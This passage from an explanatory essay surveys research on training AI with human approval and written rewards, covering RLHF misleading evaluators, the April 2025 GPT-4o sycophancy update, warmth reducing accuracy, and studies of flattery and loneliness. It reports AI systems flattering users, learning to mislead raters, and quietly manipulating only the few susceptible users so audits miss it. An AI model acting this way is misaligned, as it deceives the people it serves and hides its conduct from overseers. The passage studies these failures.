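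Wen's team replied to the critique in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They said they had withheld the stories from the specially trained reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long texts, and that training software commonly cuts texts short.

The critics have shown that the story experiment is poor evidence about well-run training, but not that the effect goes away. They reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. In one test, they kept the missing and shortened stories but used the newer language model. Accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, but it stayed close to guessing. This test does not rule out Wen and colleagues' claim, which was only that approval rises much more than correctness. The programming result is stronger evidence. About a third of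 the programming problems were cut short too, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

The flawed experiment may be the more relevant one for comfort. A reward model trained on videos of rescues would have no access to the child's feelings, much as Wen and colleagues' reward models had no access to the story. The critics could supply the missing text. The nearest equivalent for the robot would be to show raters what each child later said about their feelings during the rescue.

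## Is pleasing people the same as comforting them?

People who watch a rescue on video may mistake frightened silence for calm. A developer could avoid this by asking the person who needs comfort. Chatbot companies already collect such answers when users give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But a thumbs-up shows only that the user approved of the reply. The reply may have left them just as distressed as before, or worse off a month later.

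Suppose a sixteen-year-old has quarrelled with her best friend and writes to a chatbot at midnight because she can't sleep. She was mostly in the wrong. Here are three possible replies, with invented outcomes:

| Reply | Her rating | An hour later | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her she did nothing wrong and her friend treated her badly | Thumbs-up | Angry and wide awake | The friends are not speaking |
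| Chats about her favourite series until she is tired | No rating | Asleep | The friends are polite but distant |
| Asks how her friend might have felt and suggests an apology | Thumbs-down | Still upset | The friends have made up |

Training the chatbot on ratings would produce the first kind of reply, training on distress an hour later the second, and training on how the friendship turned out the third. The everyday meaning of comfort is closest to relieving distress, although most people would hesitate to call a reply comforting if it did lasting damage. RLVER attempts to measure relief with an emotion score, but only until the conversation ends.

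A kind and truthful reply can often please a frightened person, calm them and leave them better off. The practical question is whether training a model on human approval makes such replies more common.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

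OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented scores show how an extra signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal gives a balanced reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. On the primary signal alone, the balanced reply wins. If ratings make up 40 percent of the reward, the totals are:

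- balanced: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68
- flattering: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

Training now favours flattery, even though the primary signal still counts for more than the ratings. With these scores, the switch happens once ratings make up more than a third of the reward. OpenAI says each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. It did not publish the real weights or how much each change added to the sycophancy, so the ratings' share is uncertain. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, which OpenAI says can worsen sycophancy in some cases.

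Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the trial measured approval again, through ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it could hardly show that approval was the wrong target. The automated tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

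The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Testers' impressions had been a better guide than the measurements, though nobody could turn them into a score. OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and block a release over problems of personality or honesty even when the measurements looked good.

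OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with replies that people regret the next day. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and the girl in the example might stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that kept telling her she was right.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that research on aligning AI usually assumes people's goals are stable and independent of the system, but a long relationship with a chatbot can change what a person wants. Someone who has used a chatbot for two years may be satisfied with it partly because it has shaped their standards.

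### When only a few users are easy to manipulate

The GPT-4o update changed the chatbot's behaviour broadly, which presumably made the problem easier to notice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes a form of the problem that would be harder to spot. Language models trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

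No developer has to intend this. If a manipulative reply earns extra approval from susceptible users but annoys the others, the policy with the highest total reward manipulates only the susceptible users. A language model can do this if people's writing shows which group they are in.

Ordinary checks could easily miss the result. If 2 percent of conversations involve a susceptible user, an auditor who read 50 at random would have about a 36 percent chance of seeing none of them (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The average rating would also look excellent. A developer would have to search specifically for conversations with vulnerable people and have some idea of what makes them vulnerable.

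The susceptible users were simulated, so the experiment shows what training can produce but not what share of real users are at risk. That share may be higher for a chatbot meant for comfort, because distressed people are its main audience.

### Training a model to sound warm

A developer might try to avoid these problems by training only the chatbot's tone, without users' ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else changes when a model learns to sound warm. They used five models from 2024, from Llama-8b (8 billion parameters) to GPT-4o.

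The team took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained the five models to imitate the rewritten replies. They checked the tone with a measure from *HumT DumT* that compares how likely a text is to follow phrases like "My friend said" and "The stranger said". Human ratings confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

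The team then asked the original and warm models questions with known answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong between 4 and 35 percent of the time, depending on the test. The warm models were wrong more often on all four tests, by an average of 4.9 to 8.6 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

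The team also added a sentence or two to the questions, such as a remark that the user was feeling down or a wrong guess at the answer. This changed the gap between the warm and original models:

| Content of the message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
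| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness made a clear difference, unlike anger and happiness. That is a problem for a comforting machine, which is meant for sad people. A trapped child who says "I'm scared, but I think I can climb out by myself" is expressing both an emotion and a belief that may be false, and a system that agrees with the belief to be kind could get the child killed.

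### Whether warmth itself is to blame

Any extra training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the warm models' additional errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on one test. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

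The most informative check trained three of the models on the same conversations in a direct, concise and unemotional style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. This makes it unlikely that the conversations or the training procedure caused the warm models' mistakes. Telling models to be warm without retraining them also increased errors, but by less and not as consistently.

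The experiment is weaker evidence about warmth in general, because the team produced warmth partly by training the models to validate users' feelings. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), prints the instructions for rewriting the replies. The new replies had to sound like somebody's "closest and most supportive friend", reassuring users and validating their feelings, while keeping every fact unchanged. The models seem to have extended this validation from feelings to facts.

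Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that warmth and agreement go together in human writing, since people often soften the truth to protect a relationship. If so, this is another case of training on a feature that accompanies the goal but isn't the goal itself. A good nurse can be warm while giving a patient unwelcome news, and the researchers suggest training on examples of this, such as replies by skilled therapists. They have not shown that this would work. Their study shows that one common, inexpensive way of making models warm makes models of that generation less accurate, but they do not claim that every way would.

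### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how AI flattery affects people who have quarrelled with someone. They first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every one of these posts. Eleven leading language models still sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases on average.

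The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, people imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. Afterwards, everyone rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising.

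People who received flattering replies were more convinced they were right, by 25 percent in the live chats and by 43 and 62 percent in the imagined disputes. They were also less willing to make amends, by 10 percent in the live chats and by 21 and 28 percent in the imagined disputes. Yet they rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again. Training on such ratings would therefore favour replies that make people less willing to make amends.

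One of the experiments also varied the tone. A warm, human-like reply and a neutral, machine-like one had much the same effect on people's willingness to make amends, so the difference came from whether the reply took their side. This fits with the warmth study. A friendly tone seems fairly harmless to the reader, but training a model to adopt one can make it agree more, and agreement does affect people.

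The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) offers a possible reason. The flattering replies mentioned the other person in the dispute less often and said less about how that person might see things. A chatbot could perhaps take somebody's distress seriously and still discuss the other person, as the third reply to the sixteen-year-old does.

These results call for caution because every experiment compared flattery with criticism. Part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise than they would have been without a chatbot. The team also measured intentions immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how many of these people apologised, or whether they should have. Some people in the live chats may have been in the right, and some relationships are better left unrepaired.

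### Loneliness after two or three weeks

The best evidence on longer-term outcomes comes from trials that randomly assign people to different activities and follow them for weeks. Earlier research had found that brief conversations with chatbots bring immediate benefits. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li asked whether daily use also reduces loneliness.

In the trial, 296 first-semester university students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted another student became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. Their loneliness fell by about nine percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness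 Than Talking to a Chatbot*. A chatbot can therefore make somebody feel better during a conversation without making them less lonely two weeks later.

In another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) asked people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games such as Wordle every day for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, among the 183 participants, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot, which counts against the idea that AI companions are inherently addictive.

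Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paying 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, whose members also saw others in person more often. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the break ended, among the 442 people who answered a final survey. Mood and general well-being did not clearly change.

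This result is not evidence against comforting chatbots, because about 84 percent of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3 percent of the conversations the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that during the break they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked the chatbot. A chatbot may therefore reduce contact with other people by being useful, even if it never flatters anyone.

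Effects this small also help explain why developers train on approval. To detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation 80% of the time, a simple comparison of two groups needs roughly 1,600 people in each. Zhao and colleagues needed fewer, partly because they surveyed the same people repeatedly. No developer could run such a trial for every change to a chatbot, let alone every reply, but users can give a thumbs-up in a second at no cost.

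### Young people with AI companions

The experiments mostly involved students and adults. Large surveys of adolescents can show who uses chatbots for company, but not how the chatbots affect them. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey that Gallup carried out with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. It covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice, while about 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship.

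Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers warn that they cannot tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely. AI companions appeal to 60 percent of the lonely ones and 20 percent of the others, and have no effect on anyone:

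| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an AI companion | 180 | 140 | 56% |
| Do not | 120 | 560 | 18% |

In this example, users of AI companions are three times as likely to be lonely as non-users, even though the companions had no effect on loneliness. Now suppose the companions cured the loneliness of 30 of the 180 lonely users. The share of users who are lonely would fall to 47 percent, still far above the 18 percent among non-users. A survey could therefore find that people who use AI companions are more likely to be lonely, even if the companions reduced loneliness.

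Other circumstances could also explain the link. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) reports that the same project linked well-being more closely to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. A teenager who feels unsafe at home may be both lonelier and more likely to confide in a chatbot. The same caution applies to *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which finds that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. Such predictions are a reason to run a trial with adolescents, which would still be needed to establish cause.

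### The case for giving people what they ask for

Developers still have reason to consider what users like. Kirk and colleagues cite people who say that AI companions ease their loneliness, and research suggesting that the sense of support can help prevent suicide. They also cite reports of dependence, depression and anxiety. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that 90 percent of one sample of users were lonely, compared with 53 percent of similar students, and suggests that companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress. These figures only describe who uses companions, so they can't prove a benefit, just as the Gallup survey can't prove harm. But because many users may be lonely, it is risky to take companions away before anyone knows their effects.

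The trial with first-semester students also set a demanding test by comparing the chatbot with a willing human partner. Many lonely people have no such partner at three in the morning, and some prefer a machine even so. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports on a survey in 11 countries, where over a third of young people had an AI companion. Most of them found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. The wish to confide in a machine is not new. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

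There is also the objection in principle that a developer knows far less about a user's life than the user does, and may mistake its own idea of a good life for the user's welfare. Somebody who asks for sympathy and gets a lesson in seeing both sides has good reason to resent it. OpenAI accepted part of this argument in its first account. It said no single default could suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and promised users more control over the chatbot's personality.

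This objection is strongest when people have deliberately asked for something, but someone who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering reply has not asked for flattery and may not notice it. A developer could respect people's wishes better by asking them, at a calm moment, how they want the chatbot to respond when they are upset. Some would choose sympathy without advice, and it would be paternalistic to refuse them. Respect for choice does not excuse the warm models' factual errors, though, since a person who asks about a medicine's side effects wants the right answer.

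Paternalism is mostly not a concern with the trapped child, because adults routinely make decisions for children in danger. Dependence hardly matters either, since the child will know the robot for less than an hour. But approval and relief can mislead even in that time. If the robot promises that the rescuers will arrive in five minutes, the child may love the answer and calm down at once. Ten minutes later, the rescuers still need half an hour, and the child has no reason to believe anything else the robot says.

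## Which parts of these goals can be written down after all?

A written rule that the robot may give an arrival time only if the rescuers have confirmed it would stop it from promising rescue in five minutes. A program can compare any arrival time the robot is about to give with the rescuers' latest estimate. The rule doesn't cover how to tell a frightened child that help is still half an hour away, but the robot could learn that from people's judgements. Researchers have tried several mixtures of written rules and human judgements, from a few fixed limits to rewards that consist entirely of text.

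### Fixed limits around a learned manner

Dance and Choi (2020), at Naver Labs Europe, tuned a robot that carries drinks in a café. Seven numbers control how it drives, and four of them set its maximum speed and acceleration, in a straight line and when turning. The robot cannot exceed these limits, whatever it has learned.

The other three numbers shape the reward by setting a minimum time to collision with a person, the penalty for going below it, and the penalty for an emergency stop. The robot can therefore trade distance from people for a shorter journey, but it cannot exceed its top speed.

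The team first trained a single policy in simulation to drive under many different settings, then used people's comparisons only to choose among those settings. An expert gave a plausible range for each number in the settings, and five people compared 100 pairs of recordings. In the café test, the same five people preferred the robot with the chosen settings in 28 of 30 pairs of videos. The other video in each pair used random settings from the expert's ranges, so the test does not show that choosing settings through comparisons works better than using an expert's best guess.

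A hundred comparisons is a small number; the simulated robots of 2017 needed 700, although the tasks are too different for the figures to be strictly comparable. Dance and Choi needed few because they left only seven numbers to learn, so people's preferences could change nothing else. If customers disliked the robot approaching from behind, no setting of those numbers would fix that.

A hard limit can also express a strict priority, which a weighted sum cannot. A machine with a speed limit built into its controls cannot exceed that limit, however much time doing so would save.

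### Qualities that people can name

People who cannot define a natural walk for a robot can still ask it to walk more softly. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that should walk naturally, but also more softly and with smaller steps while people are asleep. The paper's method lets a user increase or decrease such named qualities.

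The developers first rank about 200 clips by each quality. A model learns from these rankings to score any clip for softness, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as before but comparing which clip is softer instead of which is better. A second model learns to reward behaviour whose scores are close to a chosen target. The user then watches the robot and asks for more or less of a quality, and the system narrows down the target by repeatedly halving the range.

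In the main version of the method, which uses named qualities, a simulated two-legged walker reached the desired behaviour after about four pieces of feedback on average, while learning from comparisons took about 85. A car changing lanes needed 4 pieces of feedback with named qualities and 162 with comparisons. A simulated snake reached the target in 85 percent of trials with named qualities and 5 percent with comparisons.

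Richer answers explain only part of this saving. A comparison gives at most one bit of information. With two qualities, a user can ask for more, less or no change of each, which makes nine possible answers, or about 3.2 bits. Four such answers give at most 13 bits, while 85 comparisons could give up to 85. Most of the saving must come from the ranked clips, from which the system had already learned what softness looks like and that a user might care about it. Later users don't have to repeat the ranking.

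The users in these tests were computer programs, each with an exact target for how soft the walk should be. The method also failed more often near the extremes, such as very soft or very reckless movement. Users can adjust only the qualities that developers chose in advance. A nurse could ask the rescue robot to speak more slowly, but not to be less patronising unless the developers had also ranked clips by that quality.

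### Reasons attached to a choice

A rater who picks one of two clips does not say why, so the reward model may credit the wrong feature, as it did with the feeding robot's spoon. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) lets raters type a reason. For example, a rater might prefer a clip in which the robot reached its goal, but add that it went needlessly close to a group of people. A reward model trained only on the choice would learn that everything in the clip was good, including the close pass.

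In PREDILECT, GPT-4 matches the rater's reason to a short list of features that the developers wrote down, such as speed and distance to people. It also records whether the rater liked the feature and whether its value was high or low. A program then finds the stretch of the clip where the feature was highest or lowest, and training adjusts the reward for that stretch.

In two simulated tasks, the robot learned faster from 200 explained comparisons than from 400 plain ones. But a computer supplied the explanations, and on one task it always gave forward speed as the reason, which is most of what that task rewards. The study with real people is more informative. Two groups of 20 each made 400 comparisons of a robot moving among pedestrians, and only one group could give reasons. The robot trained by that group reached a reward of about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the other group's robot. This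 shows that the robot learned better from the same number of comparisons, not that people needed to make fewer.

About 11.5 percent of the time, GPT-4 misread a rater's reasons and named a feature the rater had not mentioned. Holk and colleagues also trained a robot using only the reasons that concerned safety, and it tended more strongly to stay away from people. Developers can therefore choose which kinds of reasons count, which plain comparisons do not allow.

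In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the user watches one recording and makes a remark, such as "move farther from the stove", instead of comparing two recordings. The system turns the recording into a list of numbers, *φ*, and the remark into another, *ψ*. It is trained so that a remark's numbers correspond to the difference between two recordings' numbers. The sum *φ* + *ψ* therefore represents an imaginary recording with the fault corrected, which the reward model learns to score above the original.

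The method also uses the user's choice of what to correct. The user could have mentioned speed or height but chose the stove, so the distance to the stove probably matters most. The reward model therefore learns to prefer the correction the user asked for over others the user might have requested.

Ten people used remarks to teach a real robot arm to pick up a spoon near a pan. On average, they rated this method 23.9 percent higher than learning from comparisons. They also spent 11.3 percent less time on each answer, even though they had to type. But eight of the ten found comparisons convenient, and six found remarks convenient.

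The system needs explicit remarks about features it has already encountered. Hirota and colleagues say that "Be careful around that stove" is too vague for it. This is a serious limitation for teaching a robot to comfort people, because much of what a nurse would tell it, such as "be gentle with her", is similarly vague.

### A written reward as evidence

In another approach, designers write a whole reward, but the robot is kept from taking it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps with only dirt and grass. When the robot later encounters lava, which her reward does not cover, it drives straight through.

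Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence of what she wanted. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that worked well where they tested them:

*P*(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(*βV*)

*V* is how well the resulting behaviour scores on the true reward in the test environment, and *β* reflects how skilled the designer is. The robot uses this formula to infer which rewards Alice might have meant. Her tests contained no lava, so a reward that punishes lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. The robot should therefore treat the true reward for lava as uncertain.

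The robot must then act on this doubt. In an invented example, each step costs 1. The direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and the detour takes ten steps. The robot considers three possible values for lava:

| Route | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Around it | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

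A robot that plans for the average case still drives into the lava, so the researchers had theirs plan for the worst case. In small grid worlds, it mostly avoided the lava, even when it had no lava detector and only saw unfamiliar readings. It did much worse when the designer's reward relied on a program that classified all terrain as one of the known types.

This treatment would improve the five-term comfort formula, whose designer presumably had a conscious child in mind. In tests with conscious children, a reward that stopped increasing once the heart rate fell below some healthy level would have produced the same behaviour as the formula. A robot beside a child who is losing consciousness should therefore not rely on the bonus for a falling heart rate.

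Planning for the worst case has drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that does this also avoids unfamiliar good things, like a giant pot of gold. It also needs a harmless option to fall back on. In one version, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure, which is fine on a grid, but a robot that falls silent whenever it is unsure may frighten a child. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. In a rescue, the robot would have to ask its operator.

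### Rewards that a language model writes

Eureka, the method that LAPP outperformed at setting a robot's step rate, writes the whole reward as a program. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the code of a simulated world and a one-line description of the task. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions at a time. The system trained a policy with each, kept the best reward function, and showed GPT-4 how the value of each of its terms had changed during training so it could write better ones. After five rounds, these rewards beat those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks.

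The search depended on a score for each task, such as forward speed, to pick the best reward. Ma and colleagues note that no such score is readily available for "running with natural gait". For this goal, a person watched the simulated humanoid after each round and commented in everyday language:

| What the person saw | What GPT-4 changed in the reward |
|---|---|
| A "forward squat jump" | Added rewards for alternating legs and an upright body, and a penalty for jumping |
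| A "duck walk" with a very low body | Doubled the reward for an upright body, rewarded height and penalised a low body |
| Hopping on one foot | Added a penalty for using the legs unequally |

Twenty students then watched a video of this humanoid and a video of the best humanoid from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the one shaped by the comments, although it ran slightly slower. This is modest evidence that its gait was natural, because the students judged only one pair of videos and the other humanoid was trained purely for speed.

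The result is a formula of a few lines, and people liked the robot it produced. Together with the three penalties that made a game character pass for human, it shows that a useful formula for human-like movement can exist. It does not fully refute the broader claim that such goals cannot be written down.

The weaker claim that people cannot write the formula in advance still holds. Nobody in this experiment defined natural running. The person recognised three kinds of unnatural running, one after another, and GPT-4 wrote a term to penalise each. Some of these terms are odd descriptions of running. For example, the penalty for jumping applies when both feet are off the ground, which happens in every stride of a human runner. The formula was good enough because the person kept checking the robot until its running looked right.

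Ma and colleagues also had Eureka improve rewards written by human experts. They took the results to suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. Polanyi similarly held that a list of a skill's parts is not yet the skill. If the same is true of comforting people, the nurse's list of signs could be useful even though the nurse cannot combine them into a reward.

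The procedure would be harder to repeat for comfort, though. Anyone can spot a duck walk in a second or two of video, and a bad attempt in simulation harms no one. For comfort, somebody would have to test a robot trained on each faulty reward with frightened people, and the fault might not show on video.

### Criteria in ordinary language

Rubrics go further and put the entire standard into words. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each question in a training set. A second model, the judge, decides which criteria a reply meets. The reward is:

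*r* = Σ *wⱼcⱼ* / Σ *wⱼ*

Here *cⱼ* is 1 if the reply meets criterion *j* and 0 otherwise. The weight *wⱼ* is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. Suppose the trapped child asks when the rescuers are coming, and the rubric has these four invented criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Honest but cold reply | Kind but false reply |
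|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only a confirmed arrival time | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Responds to the child's fear | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Offers the child something to do | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids promising that nothing else will fall | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The two replies get the same score, even though the rubric lists the arrival time as essential. This is the problem with weighted sums again. A designer who means "essential" literally should block the false reply outright.

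Gunjal and colleagues got the best results when they gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall score. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by doctors, this method scored up to 31 percent higher in relative terms than training on a judge's ratings without a rubric. The gap was smaller against a stronger baseline. In one test, training with rubrics scored 35.9 percent, compared with 31.7 percent for training on ratings against a model answer.

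The most successful version therefore used written criteria but let the judge decide how to weigh them. Other results show where the criteria were difficult to write. A single fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than criteria written for each question. Rubrics that a language model wrote without seeing a good answer scored 32.0 percent, barely above the stronger rival. In another test, removing all the pitfalls made no difference, perhaps because it is hard to foresee how a model will go wrong.

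These experiments covered medicine and science, where a good answer has definite content. The same small model judged answers in both training and the main tests. Comfort has fewer facts to list, and what matters changes during a conversation, so CARE writes a new rubric for every turn. Chen and colleagues report that rubrics can also supplement checks by a program, and that one mixture of the two did better than either alone. For the rescue robot, a program could check the arrival time, and a rubric could cover how the robot explains it.

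AI companies also publish general statements of how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Such text can be used for training in much the same way as a rubric. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic described in 2022, a language model compares two replies against a written principle, and its choices train a reward model. The text replaces the instructions that human raters would receive, but a model still has to judge which reply is kinder. The constitution and the Model Spec both combine some firm limits with a larger body of guidance that needs interpretation. This is roughly the same structure as in the café robot example, but with far more left to judgement.

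### Written criteria are proxies too

A critic could object that this only moves the difficulty. "Responds to the child's fear" is a stand-in for comfort, just as the loudness of crying was. A robot could satisfy it by opening every sentence with "I know you're scared", which would soon become unbearable. The model that scores the criterion also has flaws, and a robot trained hard on its scores will learn to exploit them. A longer list of criteria also doesn't close the gap that Spangher and colleagues measured between words and examples.

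The objection holds for rubrics and written rewards, because training maximises them. It applies less to fixed limits. A robot gains nothing by driving further below its speed limit, so training doesn't push it to exploit the limit. A limit can still be wrong in a particular case, for instance if the robot needs to hurry because the child has started to climb.

Writing a goal down also makes mistakes in it easier to find. The mistake in the feeding robot's learned reward was hard to see because the reward's predictions were accurate, whereas anyone who reads the comfort formula can ask how it would score an unconscious child. This helps only if somebody thinks of the right case, and people read the boat race's scoring rules without noticing their flaw.

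### Dividing up the rescue robot's job

These methods suggest a division of the work, though nobody has tested it in a rescue:

| Part of the job | What decides it |
|---|---|
| Top speed near the child, keeping the lamp out of the child's eyes, giving only confirmed arrival times | Fixed rules |
| Loudness, pace, how much the robot talks | Starting values that the child or the operator can turn up or down |
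| Choice of words, length of pauses, when to change the subject | Training on people's judgements |
| Whether a silent child is calm, what to say about an injured parent | A human operator |

The starting values could come from design rules like those of Bethel and Murphy. The last row contains the decisions where mistakes are most serious and video judgements are least reliable.

A quite crude written rule can also determine when the robot calls the operator. For example, the robot can alert the operator after a minute without an answer. Unlike a reward for answers, this rule gives the robot no reason to wake a sleeping child. If the child is only asleep, the operator just has to glance at the video.

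If the radio link fails, the robot has to make the operator's decisions itself, so the designers have to prepare for them. If someone asks about an injured parent, the robot could say that it doesn't know and that the rescuers are looking. The designers can decide the content of that answer in advance, then choose the wording by having volunteers compare versions in rehearsals.
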